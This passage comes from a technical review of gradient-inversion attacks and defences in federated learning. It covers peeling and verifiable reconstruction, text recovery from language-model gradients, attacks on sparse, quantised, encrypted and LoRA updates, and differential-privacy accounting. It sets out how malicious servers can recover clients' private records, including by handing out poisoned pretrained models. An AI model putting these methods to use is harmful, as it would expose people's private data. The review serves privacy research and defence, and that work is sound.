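The sharp drop occurs because the cascade needs isolated records on every pass. In one batch of 256, it removed 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive passes and then stalled. It first removed unusual images, such as very dark ones, which activate neurons that few others do, so people with unusual data are the most exposed. A malicious server can keep the cascade going by adjusting the first layer's biases. This method recovered 98% of ImageNet batches of 300 without the server having any data of its own.

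The method requires a network that begins with a fully connected layer whose neurons output zero below a threshold, and image networks rarely begin this way. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi tested it on a two-layer network with random weights, so their figures don't show how well it works later in training. They leave convolutional first layers and FedAvg to future work.

Several local steps would probably stop the cascade early. The ratio still recovers a record that is the only one to activate a neuron throughout these steps, but to subtract that record from the other neurons, the attacker would need its gradient at every intermediate model state, and the attacker cannot see those states. The label test has the same problem. The result therefore matters most for federations that train simple networks on tabular data with FedSGD.

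### Telling a true record from a false one

An attacker can usually tell by looking whether a photograph has been reconstructed correctly, but a false row in a table of ages, incomes and occupations can look as plausible as a true one. An attacker who can't check the rows may therefore not be able to use any of them.

In *No More Guessing*, Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how a malicious server can check its reconstructions. The server gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias, so the neurons make parallel cuts through the data and each responds to all records beyond its own cut. After rescaling, the difference between two neighbouring neurons' gradients depends only on the records in the slice between their cuts.

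The server must then determine whether a slice holds one record or several. In the next round, it divides the slice with further cuts and changes the last layer's weights, which changes each record's error by a different factor. Suppose a slice holds the same two records as before and gives $2(2,5,1) + 6(6,0,4) = (40, 10, 26)$. In the next round the errors are 3 and 4. If a new cut separates the records, the server gets $(6, 15, 3)$ and $(24, 0, 16)$, and it can rebuild the old vector by adding two thirds of the first to one and a half times the second. If the records are still together, it gets $(30, 15, 19)$, and no multiple of this vector equals the old one.

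Under the theorem's assumptions, the test is wrong with probability zero. One assumption is that the records in a slice are linearly independent, which can't hold when a slice contains more records than the table has columns.

In the main experiment, a client trained on all 2,048 of its census records in every round. The server recovered every record in 11 rounds and verified them by the 12th, with no false records. After four rounds, an earlier attack from *Cutting Through Privacy* had recovered nearly 1,000 true records, but also about 430 false ones that the attacker couldn't tell apart from the true ones. It needed 20 rounds to recover everything, even with its search precision set to the ideal value for this client's data.

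Diana and colleagues assume that clients use the model without inspecting it. A client that inspected it would find a first layer of 1,000 neurons with identical weights, so Guo and colleagues' objection about detection still applies.

### Text from large language models

An attacker can't adjust a word slightly, as it can a pixel. But it can test which words a batch contains. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into an embedding. For a linear layer with inputs $X$ and outputs $Y$, the weight gradient is

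$$\nabla_W L = X^\top \nabla_Y L$$

so in the first attention layer, every column of the gradient is a weighted sum of the embeddings in the batch. If there are few tokens, these columns span only a small part of the embedding space, and the attacker can discard tokens whose embeddings lie outside it. An earlier attack, DAGER, uses this to recover whole batches exactly. It struggles with long texts, because the columns then span nearly the whole space and almost every token passes. Sixteen texts of 512 tokens contain 8,192 tokens, while an embedding in the smallest GPT-2 model has 768 numbers.

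Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, designed an attack for such mixed gradients. It first scores each token separately against the layer's attention heads, the parallel parts that each have their own slice of the gradient, and keeps the tokens that fit best. It then assembles these tokens into candidate texts, favouring fluent ones. Finally, it looks for a small set of candidates whose gradients $g_i$ add up to the observed one:

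$$g \approx \sum_{i \in \mathcal{S}} \alpha_i\, g_i$$

At each step, the search adds to the set $\mathcal{S}$ the candidate whose gradient best matches what is still unexplained, refits the weights $\alpha_i$ and subtracts the result. It stops when $\mathcal{S}$ is as large as the batch. This resembles peeling but has no certificate of correctness. If the true text isn't among the candidates, the search may return fluent but incorrect text.

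Li and Li tested SOMP on models with up to eight billion parameters. It reconstructed long texts in batches of 16 much more faithfully than earlier attacks, and it still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128. In the published examples, DAGER merges reviews that have similar openings, while SOMP mostly keeps them separate.

If a client takes several local steps before sending its weight delta, this should harm the first stage of reconstruction less than the last. The delta is a sum of gradients, so its columns are still weighted sums of embeddings, provided that local training hardly changes the embeddings. However, these embeddings now come from every text the client used, so they fill the space sooner. The last stage suffers more because it compares the delta with gradients computed at a single model, while the client computed its gradients at several. All this assumes plain gradient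 steps. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, rescales each entry separately, which destroys the pattern in the columns. Clients that train only small adapters send a different kind of delta.

### One round or many

FedLeak, SOMP, the peeling attack and the two-stage attack by Zhu and colleagues all reconstruct records from a single round. Fan and colleagues attacked at several points in training but didn't combine the rounds. The verifiable attack combines rounds, but its server is malicious and the client uses the same full dataset each round.

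The passive attacks that combine rounds were tested under easier conditions. TGIAs-RO tolerates client sampling but needs clients that take one step on fixed batches, and AGIC combined only two epochs of four-step updates. Neither was tested on clients that make a full local pass over their data, one of the most common settings Fan and colleagues found in practice. Later deltas from such a client should add information, but nobody knows how much of it can be recovered when the client takes 12 steps the attacker can't see and reshuffles its data each round.

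Extra rounds might help peeling more than they help any of the searches. If the cascade stalls after recovering 61 of 256 records and the client uses the same batch again, the server can compute those 61 records' contribution to the new gradient exactly and subtract it before peeling again. The model's weights would be slightly different in the new round, and some of them may isolate records among the remaining 195 that the first round left mixed.

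## Sending only differences, sparse updates or adapters

Sending a delta instead of the whole model doesn't protect a client's data any better from the server, since the earlier attacks all work on the delta. The server sent out the starting model $w_t$, so it can subtract $w_t$ from $w_k$ to get $\Delta_k$, or add $w_t$ to $\Delta_k$ to get $w_k$. Apart from rounding, the two messages therefore give the same information to the server and to anyone else who has the starting model, such as another client.

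### An eavesdropper without the model

Sending deltas can hinder an eavesdropper who never sees a full model, such as one who intercepts only a client's uploads. Gradient inversion compares the delta with the gradient that guessed records would produce, and the attacker can't compute that gradient without the starting parameters.

However, an eavesdropper can recover some data without the model. Dividing a client's weight changes by its bias change can give the client's record, and the attack in *Fidel* uses only this ratio. The eavesdropper could not work out the record's label, because that requires the model's prediction. In a text model, the non-zero rows of the delta show which words the client used.

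The remaining protection ends as soon as one global model leaks. Write $G_r = w_{r+1} - w_r$ for the global delta of round $r$. An eavesdropper who has logged the global deltas and obtains the model $w_s$ can calculate every later one:

$$w_t = w_s + \sum_{r=s}^{t-1} G_r$$

An eavesdropper who has recorded the global deltas and obtains one full model can add deltas to recover later models and subtract them to recover earlier ones. A careless client could leak that model, or it could be a public pretrained model that the federation started with, or the finished model if the operator publishes it. The eavesdropper can then attack each stored client delta from the right starting point. If the eavesdropper missed a round, every model reconstructed across that round is off by its global delta. Ordinary encryption of the connection is a better defence against this attacker than sending only differences.

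### Attacking clients that send weights

Some designers have made the opposite bet and had clients send weights because gradients were known to leak. Zhao, Luo and Ding (2024), in *Deep Leakage from Model in Federated Learning*, attacked such clients. Their attacker sees the global model and the client's returned model but doesn't know the learning rate. After one local step, $w_t - w_k = \eta g^*$, where $g^*$ is the client's gradient. The learning rate affects only the length of this difference, so dividing both sides by their lengths removes it:

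$$\frac{w_t - w_k}{\lVert w_t - w_k \rVert} = \frac{g^*}{\lVert g^* \rVert}$$

The attack then searches for an image and label whose gradient, also scaled to length 1, is as close as possible to the left-hand side. A simpler version leaves the differences unscaled and adjusts a guess at $1/\eta$ along with the image, but its results depend heavily on the initial guess. On the small image network LeNet, where the true value was 100, the reconstructed images were unrecognisable when the guess started at 100 or below, and best when it started at 120.

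The main test used two small networks and fifty images from three datasets of digits and small photographs. Zhao and colleagues counted an image as recovered if its reconstruction scored above 30 dB. The normalised attack recovered 92% of the images, compared with 68% for the version with the guessed learning rate and 64% for the original gradient attack by Zhu, Liu and Han.

The original attack did worse because its search often failed, not because weights leak more than gradients. When Zhao and colleagues gave it the true gradient multiplied by a wrong factor, between 0.9 and 1.1, its success rate rose from 67% to between 79% and 85%. The normalised attack minimises twice the cosine distance that Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2020, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. In the same test, the cosine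 attack recovered 90% of the images, one fewer out of fifty than the normalised attack.

### What deltas make possible

Deltas do have a practical advantage, which is that the client can limit or shrink them without damaging the rest of the model. To clip a delta to a maximum length $C$, the client sends

$$\Delta_k \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right)$$

With a bound of 1, a delta of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size. Scaling down the full weights this way would also shrink everything the model had learned from other clients. The bound on each client's contribution later allows added noise to give a formal guarantee.

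Compression works for a similar reason. If a client sets a small entry of its delta to zero, the server leaves that parameter unchanged, whereas setting a weight to zero removes part of the model. Zhao and colleagues tested setting weights to zero as a defence. On a fully connected network, the attack's reconstructions still exceeded 35 dB with about 20% of the weights set to zero, and the attack failed only at around 50%, whereas on LeNet it failed at 1%.

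The LeNet result probably reflects the weakness of the attack more than the strength of the defence. Suppose training changes a weight of 0.05 by 0.001 and the client then sets the weight to zero. The attacker sees a change of $-0.05$, fifty times larger than the real one, and a few such entries can ruin the match. But zeros are easy to spot, so an attacker could leave those entries out of the comparison.

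### Sending only the largest changes

In top-k sparsification, the client sends the $k$ entries of its update with the largest absolute values, along with their positions, and the server treats the rest as zero. In *Secure Aggregation with Top-K Sparsification in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Tang and Zhu (2026) kept accuracy comparable to that of full gradients while clients sent only 1% of the entries.

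Compressing updates saves bandwidth but protects privacy less than it first seemed to. Zhu and colleagues judged pruning to be the most effective defence against their 2019 attack, but Yue, Jin and colleagues (2022) showed in *Gradient Obfuscation Gives a False Sense of Security in Federated Learning* that much of this apparent protection came from the weakness of the attacks. Their clients held 16 photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, made five local passes over them and sent only the top 5% of entries in the update. The attacker searched for versions of the photographs at a quarter of the height and width, which cut the unknowns per picture from 49,152 to 3,072. A neural network then enlarged and sharpened the results, producing recognisable pictures.

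That network was trained on public ImageNet photographs, and the clients' pictures came from another part of ImageNet, so some of the sharp detail may have come from the network rather than the updates. Without the network, reconstructions from uncompressed updates were blurred and distorted but still showed some of the pictures' structure.

Combining rounds also helps the attacker. TGIAs-RO looks for one batch that fits several gradients. When clients set 40% of their gradient entries to zero, it kept SSIM above 0.7 on batches of eight ImageNet photographs, while the single-round attacks that Li and colleagues tested alongside it fell below 0.2. Ten gradients with 60% of their entries contain six times as many numbers as one complete gradient. The test covered one network, AlexNet, and one level of masking, so it doesn't show how much sparser the updates must be to stop the attack.

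*FedMPDD* (Rostami and Kia, 2025) compared several compression methods on small image networks. With top-k, a random projection or low-rank adapters, clients needed to upload about 2 GB in total to reach 60% accuracy, compared with more than 470 GB for full gradients. But images reconstructed from these three kinds of update still had an SSIM of 0.74 to 0.91.

The positions of the entries can also leak information. In a text model, they may directly reveal words in the client's data. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) therefore requires protection for the positions as well as the values. Ordinary secure aggregation works poorly with sparse updates because its masks cancel only if all clients send entries at the same positions, and each client's largest entries are at different positions. Tang and Zhu avoid this problem with random masks and permutations, and move most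 of the overhead to a phase before training.

### Fewer bits per entry

Quantisation keeps every entry but rounds it to one of a few levels. Yue and colleagues recovered recognisable photographs from updates with 3-bit entries, and even from 1-bit updates that gave only the sign of each entry. To attack the 1-bit updates, they replaced the jump from $-1$ to $1$ with a smooth curve, $\tanh$, so that they could still calculate how to adjust the pixels. The resulting pictures had less contrast because signs omit the size of each entry, but the main objects and much of the background were visible.

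An observer can also use many rounds to undo one common form of rounding. QSGD, a widely used quantiser, rounds up or down at random so that the result is right on average. If the levels are 0 and 1, an entry of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. An observer who sees the same entry rounded 100 times can average the results and will typically be off by about 0.05. This requires the client's gradient to stay the same, for example because the client uses all its data and the global model has stopped changing. Averaging doesn't help against rounding to the nearest level, which gives the same result every time.

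QSGD saved less bandwidth than the other methods in Rostami and Kia's comparison. It needed more than 117 GB to reach 60% accuracy, and the reconstructions still showed substantial leakage.

### Encrypting part of the update

Homomorphic encryption lets the server add up values without decrypting them. It doesn't reduce accuracy, but it can multiply communication by 10 to 100. Selective encryption reduces this overhead by encrypting only some entries, but it requires choosing which ones to encrypt.

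*Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of choosing which entries to encrypt. The attacker knew the label, saw every unencrypted entry exactly and faced batches of one record. The table gives the smallest share of entries that clients had to encrypt to keep the reconstruction's LPIPS at 0.3 or more for images, or its word overlap with the original at 20% or less for text. "Most sensitive" means the entries that react most to small changes in the input, and a dash means no share in the tested range was enough.

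| Attack and model | Largest gradients | Largest gradient × weight | Most sensitive | Largest weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine search, LeNet | 20% | 20% | 30% | – |
| Cosine search, larger convolutional network | 20% | 30% | 30% | – |
| LAMP, BERT | 40% | 60% | – | – |
| LAMP, GPT-2 | 10% | 30–50% | 60% or – | – |
| DAGER, GPT-2 | 1% | 2–4% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.2% |

BERT and GPT-2 are language models, and LAMP is an attack that searches for text whose gradient matches the observed one. Choosing the largest gradients worked best against both searches and adequately against DAGER. It also needs no extra calculation, while even approximating sensitivity took nearly an hour for BERT.

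Hiding the parts of a model that seem important doesn't stop every attack. When clients encrypted all of GPT-2's attention layers, which make up 23% of the entries, LAMP's reconstructions still had a 71% word overlap with the originals. The same encryption stopped DAGER completely, because DAGER needs those layers.

These results also help explain why top-k protects so little. It sends exactly the entries that selective encryption should hide and leaves out the ones that matter least to an attacker. FedLeak, the stronger search by Fan and colleagues, even ignores half of the entries by design.

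These percentages are not safe settings for a real system, though. Gu and colleagues tested only ten images and, for LAMP, five texts from each dataset, and their image reconstruction attack dates from 2020. They also attacked only single gradients. If a client ranks its entries again each round, it may encrypt an entry in one round and send it unencrypted in the next.

### Low-rank adapters

Large pretrained models have made another kind of reduced update common. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the client freezes a layer's weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only a small correction, so that the layer uses

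$$W = W_0 + UV$$

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W_0$ has a million entries. If the rank is 8, $U$ is 1,000 by 8 and $V$ is 8 by 1,000, so the client sends 16,000 numbers. *HE-OFT* (2026) observes that federated fine-tuning methods of this kind send little data but leave all of it unprotected.

The small object can still contain a record. Let $x$ be the layer's input for a single record and $\delta$ the list of errors at its outputs. The gradient for the full matrix is $\delta x^\top$, and the chain rule gives

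$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial V} = (U^\top \delta)\, x^\top$$

Every non-zero row of this gradient is a multiple of $x$, whatever the rank. If there are several records, or several tokens in a text, each row is a linear combination of them, and a layer of rank $r$ gives at most $r$ independent combinations. DAGER therefore fails on adapters when the number of tokens exceeds the rank.

A malicious server can avoid that limit. *Gradient Inversion Attacks on Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Sami, Sen and colleagues, 2025) recovered large batches of images from the gradients of adapters, small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model. *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) extended this to LoRA, for text as well as images, by giving clients a poisoned pretrained model that copies their data into the gradients. But such tampering may not last. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (Badiya, Manna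 and colleagues, 2026) ran the 2025 attack through complete FedAvg training. The attack recovered nothing once the poisoned weights had changed, and the model was useless too.

Badiya and colleagues' own attack targets vision transformers and needs no poisoned weights. These models cut an image into patches and use lists of numbers called positional embeddings to record where each patch belongs. LoRA normally freezes these embeddings, so the client sends no gradient for them, and reconstructions often have their patches jumbled. In the attack, the server specifies a model with trainable positional embeddings in every layer. It then searches for an image whose gradients match those the client sends for both the adapters and the positional embeddings, using an image generator to keep the guesses realistic.

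Adding the positional gradients raised PSNR from 15.8 to 25.9 dB for one CIFAR-10 photograph and one local step. The gain was 7.8 dB on faces and 11.7 dB on cars. Because the same generator was used with and without these gradients, the improvement must come from the client's update and not from what the generator learned about typical pictures. Lowering the LoRA rank from 128 to 16 didn't remove the gain. At rank 128, clients already exposed only about 3.5 million gradient entries, compared with 21 million for full fine-tuning.

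The attack is much weaker in more realistic conditions. It reached 21.0 dB with a batch of four, but its advantage shrank with batches of 16 and 32. When clients held 16 photographs and took two to eight local steps, it reached only 13.1 to 13.6 dB, less than the roughly 14 dB of an older attack without the extra embeddings.

A server that changes the model to make updates leak more is malicious under the usual definition, but Badiya and colleagues call theirs honest-but-curious because it announces the design and the design doesn't harm the model. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 97.8% with the trainable embeddings and 97.7% without. Whichever label applies, clients would have a hard time objecting, since the change looks like an ordinary improvement.

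Clients can combine adapters with selective encryption. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) measured how much information the unencrypted part of an adapter gives about the whole. Encrypting the most important parameters first reduced this information fastest, and encrypting randomly chosen parameters reduced it less.

### A different subset each round

If a client sends a new random part of its update in each round, an observer may be able to collect the whole update over time. If the client sends a random 10% of the entries each round and its gradient never changes, then after $T$ rounds the observer has seen $1 - 0.9^T$ of the entries, which is 65% after 10 rounds, 90% after 22 and 99% after 44.

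A changing gradient prevents this simple collection, but an attacker who wants the records doesn't need to complete any gradient. It can look for one batch that fits whatever arrived in each round:

$$\min_{\hat X} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert m_t \odot \big(g(w_t; \hat X, Y) - g_t^*\big) \rVert^2$$

Here $m_t$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks the entries sent in round $t$. Like TGIAs-RO, this depends on the client reusing the same records.

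*Why Go Full?* (2024), a paper on training one layer at a time, argues that sending only the current layer preserves privacy. Its reconstructions from single layers were poor, but the test used the original 2019 search on one layer at a time, so it doesn't show what an attacker could do with all the layers sent over a training cycle. For text, even a single layer may reveal training data. In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees*, Li, Xu and Dras (2024) recovered training text from the gradients of individual modules of a language model, and even from parts of modules.

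Sending fewer parameters can make an attack easier. In a test on chest X-rays, *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2022) recovered useful image features only from clients that had frozen their batch normalisation layers, and nothing recognisable from clients that trained the whole model. The successful reconstructions were rough, averaging at most 12.3 dB.

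FedMPDD, Rostami and Kia's own method, hides every entry by mixing. The client multiplies its gradient by $m$ random lists of $+1$s and $-1$s, adds up each result, and sends the $m$ sums with the random seed that produced the lists. For a gradient of $d$ entries, each round gives the server $m$ equations. Rostami and Kia prove that a gradient that never changes stays hidden only while

$$T < \frac{d}{m}$$

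With a million parameters and 100 sums, that allows 10,000 rounds. Their LeNet has only 13,426 parameters and they used 600 sums, so the limit is 22 rounds. Reconstructions from this network had an SSIM below 0.04 throughout 100 epochs, but the attacks were run at separate stages of training.

Rostami and Kia expect changes in the gradient to add protection. These changes do make the gradient harder to recover, but they give less protection to a record that the client uses repeatedly. A 28 by 28 image has 784 unknown pixels, so two rounds of 600 sums already give more equations than unknowns. Their lower bound on the reconstruction error doesn't rule out recovering the image, because it assumes that the attacker compares its guess with the distorted gradient the server rebuilds. The server knows the seed, so it could instead apply the same random lists to the gradient of its guess and compare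 the sums directly, in which case the client's real image would match exactly.

A system can also avoid the build-up of equations by not sending repeated updates. *HE-OFT* fine-tunes a model in a single encrypted exchange, so an observer can only attack the finished model, and such attacks are weaker.

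## Clipping and noise over many rounds

If a client sends fewer numbers, the server gets fewer equations about the client's records, but those equations are exact, and every round adds more. Noise makes each equation approximate. The protection this gives over hundreds of rounds depends on the size of the noise relative to the maximum delta length, which is set by clipping.

### Clipping alone

Clipping a whole delta rescales it without changing its direction or the ratio of a neuron's weight change to its bias change. Cosine matching and simple division therefore work as well as they do without clipping.

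Clipping each record's gradient before averaging changes the delta by changing how much each record contributes. In the linear example with two records, the gradients have lengths of 11.1 and 43.7, and the ratio of weight to bias gradient is $(5, 1.25, 3.25)$, which is one quarter the first record and three quarters the second. If the client clips both gradients to a length of 10, the ratio becomes about $(3.73, 2.83, 2.30)$, which is 57% the first record and 43% the second. The result is still a mixture of the same two records, and an attacker who knows the clipping bound can clip its fake records' gradients in the same way. With one record per batch, clipping hides only the gradient's length.

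Some clients clip each layer separately. *CENSOR* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker can estimate the bound from the lengths of the layers it receives. Clients can also limit each entry to a fixed range, which changes the direction of the update. Zhang and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet photographs per attack. One attack got worse, from 17.9 to 14.8 dB, but the cosine search by Geiping and colleagues improved from 17.8 to 18.9 dB. With so few images, that improvement may be chance.

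### Adding noise to FedAvg

Differential privacy uses clipping for a different purpose. If no client can move the result by more than a known distance, a known amount of noise can hide whether the client took part. A randomised procedure $M$ has a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$ if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one unit and any set of outcomes $S$,

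$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

In 2018, McMahan and other Google researchers published a version of FedAvg with this property. One round goes as follows:

1. The server picks clients at random, $K$ of them on average.
2. Each client trains as usual and clips its delta to length $C$.
3. The clients or the server add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $zC$ to every entry of the sum.
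4. The server divides by $K$ and updates the global model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_k \Delta_k \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert \Delta_k \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, z^2C^2 I)\right)$$

The number $z$ is called the noise multiplier. The clients can all count equally, so a client with many records can't outweigh the bound.

Who adds the noise determines whom it protects against:

| Who adds the noise | Noise per entry of the average | Whom it protects against |
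|---|---|---|
| Each client, in full | $zC/\sqrt{K}$ | The server, other clients and anyone with the finished model |
| Each client, a small share, with secure aggregation | $zC/K$ | The same, as long as the server sees only the sum |
| The server | $zC/K$ | Other clients and anyone with the finished model, but not the server |

If each of 100 clients in a round adds the full amount of noise, the average update is ten times noisier than if the server adds that amount once. If each client adds only a small share, the average avoids this extra noise, but the total noise falls short when clients drop out or leave out their share.

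### Records, clients and trends

The "unit" in the definition can be one record or one client. For record-level protection, a client clips and adds noise during its local training. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, give the usual form of a local step:

$$v_{s+1} = v_s - \eta\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}\left(0, \frac{C^2\sigma^2}{B^2} I\right)\right)$$

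Here $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$, and $B$ is the batch size. The noise must satisfy

$$\sigma \ge c\,\frac{q\sqrt{\tau \ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $q$ is the share of the client's records in each batch, $\tau$ the number of local steps and $c$ a constant. If $\tau$ counts only the steps of one round, the budget covers only that round. To keep the same budget over 100 rounds, the client needs ten times the noise.

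A record-level guarantee does not cover trends. If a hospital's share of pneumonia scans rises from 10% to 20% of 1,000 scans, about 100 records have changed. With a failure probability of zero, $\varepsilon$ for 100 records is 100 times the value for one record, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1 per record becomes 100 for the trend.

A client-level guarantee covers the trend if the accounting includes every round the client joins. An observer who can hardly tell whether the hospital took part can't follow its case mix either. However, if the server adds the noise, the server can still follow the case mix. A client-level guarantee also doesn't hide a trend that all the clients share.

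### What averaging does to noise

Suppose a client sends the same delta in $T$ rounds, each time with fresh noise of standard deviation $zC$ per entry. The average of the $T$ messages is the delta plus noise of standard deviation $zC/\sqrt{T}$ per entry. With $z = 10$, averaging 100 rounds reduces this from $10C$ to $C$.

For a model with a million parameters, that still doesn't make the delta visible, because the remaining noise has a total length of about $1{,}000\,C$ and the delta has a length of at most $C$. But checking whether a particular record is present is easier. If an attacker knows what the delta would be with that record, it can measure the average's component in that direction and ignore the noise in all other directions. After a hundred rounds, the signal in that direction is as large as the standard deviation of the noise. FedMIA benefits from additional rounds in a similar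 way.

Privacy accounting assumes an attacker of this kind. After $T$ rounds, the signal is at most $\sqrt{T}/z$ standard deviations, and half the square of this number is a standard measure of the total privacy loss:

$$\rho = \frac{T}{2z^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$$

The table applies this to a client that takes part in every round, with noise ten times the clipping bound and $\delta = 10^{-5}$.

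| Rounds | Signal, in standard deviations | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.485 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 5 | 20 |

The budget grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds at first, and faster later. The formula applies even if the client's delta changes from round to round. An attacker can't usefully average changing deltas, but it can search for one batch whose gradients fit all the noisy updates. With Gaussian noise, the most likely batch is the one whose gradients have the smallest total squared distance from those updates.

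### Random participation

A client that joins only some rounds loses less privacy, and how much less depends on whether the observer knows which rounds it joined. Suppose training takes 10,000 rounds with the same noise as before.

| Participation | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 50 | 98 |
| 100 rounds that the observer knows | 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Each round with a 1% chance, and the observer doesn't know which | about 0.005 | about 0.5 |

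An observer that knows which rounds the client joined can ignore the others. If it doesn't know, the client's few contributions are spread over 10,000 rounds, and the signal falls from $\sqrt{T}/z$ to about $q\sqrt{T}/z$, where $q$ is now the chance of joining a round. The server normally invites the clients, so it knows which rounds they joined. Published privacy budgets that assume the sampling is hidden therefore hold against people who see only the models, but often not against the server.

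The phones that take part are also a poor random sample. Phones train when they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi, so which ones take part depends partly on their owners' habits.

### Correlated noise

DP-FTRL, which Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives a privacy guarantee without random sampling. It uses the fact that the global model after $t$ rounds is the starting model plus the sum of all updates so far. If each round adds independent noise, that sum contains $t$ noise terms.

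DP-FTRL instead adds noise to the total for each round, each pair of rounds, each block of four, and so on. To release the total after seven rounds, the server adds the noisy totals for rounds 1 to 4, rounds 5 and 6, and round 7, so the result contains three pieces of noise rather than seven.

Each piece of noise has to be larger, because a client that joins once affects one group of rounds of every size. With 1,024 rounds there are 11 group sizes, so each piece must be $\sqrt{11} \approx 3.3$ times as large. But any total before the last round needs at most ten pieces. After 1,023 rounds, the model contains $\sqrt{10} \times \sqrt{11} \approx 10.5$ units of noise, compared with $\sqrt{1{,}023} \approx 32$ for independent noise with the same privacy guarantee for a client that joins once.

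The noise in successive global deltas partly cancels, so an observer who adds up the deltas removes more of it than if the noise were independent. The privacy accounting already covers this, but only for limited participation, so the operator must limit how often a client joins or how soon it may return. A phone can enforce such a waiting period itself. The server usually generates the correlated noise, so clients still have to trust it.

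### Noise that fades away

Maithripala and colleagues prove that a finite budget can cover an unlimited number of rounds in the serverless systems that exchange two lists of numbers, even though the noise shrinks geometrically. This seems to contradict the table above, where the noise is constant and the budget keeps growing.

This is because their guarantee hides a narrower kind of difference, between two versions of a client whose gradients differ by the same fixed vector at every model. Gradient tracking uses the client's first gradient and then only the changes between successive gradients, in which the fixed vector cancels. The difference therefore enters only at the start, and its effect on later messages fades. The noise can fade too, as long as it does so slowly enough.

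In the linear regression example, where the gradient is $Aw - b$, this guarantee covers a change in $b$ but not in $A$, so it could hide a change in a client's labels but not, in general, a change in its inputs. Another drawback is that the noise added to the gradient tracker shifts the point to which the clients' models converge.

### From epsilon to a limit on reconstruction

*Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) turns a privacy budget, such as 5.3, into a limit on the chance that an attacker can recover someone's record, such as a photograph. The attacker knows every other record and succeeds if its reconstruction of the missing one is close enough by a chosen measure. Let $\kappa$ be the attacker's best chance of success by guessing, before it sees any output.

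If the failure probability is zero, the argument takes two steps. Had the training not used the record, the output would tell the attacker nothing about it, so the chance of success would be at most $\kappa$. Differential privacy then allows the real output to multiply the probability of any event by at most $e^\varepsilon$. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le \kappa\, e^{\varepsilon}$$

With a non-zero failure probability, $\delta$ is added to the right-hand side.

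Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle (2023), in *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD*, got tighter limits by working with the noise directly instead of going through $\varepsilon$. For Gaussian noise and a client or record that takes part in every round, their approach gives

$$\Pr[\text{success}] \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\kappa) + \frac{\sqrt{T}}{z}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the same function as in FedMIA's score. The table again uses noise ten times the clipping bound. It compares a record that the attacker would guess once in a million tries with a yes-or-no fact that it would guess half the time.

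| Rounds | One-in-a-million record, limit from $\varepsilon$ | Same record, limit from the noise | Yes-or-no fact, limit from the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 in a million | 1.6 in a million | 54% |
| 100 | 210 in a million | 87 in a million | 84% |
| 1,000 | none | 5.6% | 99.9% |

A privacy budget that barely hides whether someone smokes can still rule out reconstructing a detailed photograph. The limit depends heavily on $\kappa$, the attacker's chance of success before seeing any updates, which is hard to estimate. If the attacker knows that a hospital has only a few kinds of scan, this chance is much higher than one in a million. After enough rounds, the limit is no longer useful for any value of $\kappa$.

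*Advancing Practical Homomorphic Encryption for Federated Learning* (2025) derives a lower bound on the attacker's reconstruction error, rather than bounding the chance of success, for clients that add noise and encrypt part of their gradients. It uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly the observed numbers depend on the unknown ones. The bound rises when clients encrypt a larger share of the entries and when the gradient is less sensitive to the data.

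Fisher information also shows the effect of many rounds, because information from independent noise adds up. Suppose a record is a single number $x$, and the client sends $a x$ plus noise with standard deviation $s$ in each of $T$ rounds. Any unbiased estimate of $x$ then has a variance of at least

$$\frac{s^2}{T a^2}$$

so the minimum typical error halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. Attackers who use knowledge of what pictures look like are not unbiased, and they can do better than this simple bound.

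### Attacks trained on noisy updates

Early tests overestimated how well noise protects training data, because the attacks they used didn't account for it. In *Learning To Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to reconstruct images despite the noise. The attacker computes gradients for its own images on the current global model, adds the same kind of noise as the clients, and trains the network to recover the images from the noisy gradients. It then applies the network to the gradient a client sent, to reconstruct that client's images.

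The test used single CIFAR-10 images, a LeNet with about 15,000 parameters and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean squared error was 0.012 for the trained attack, 0.150 for the cosine search and 0.124 for a search that used an image generator. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical pixel was off by 11% of that range with the trained attack and by 35% to 39% with the others. Without noise, the generator-based search was the best of the three.

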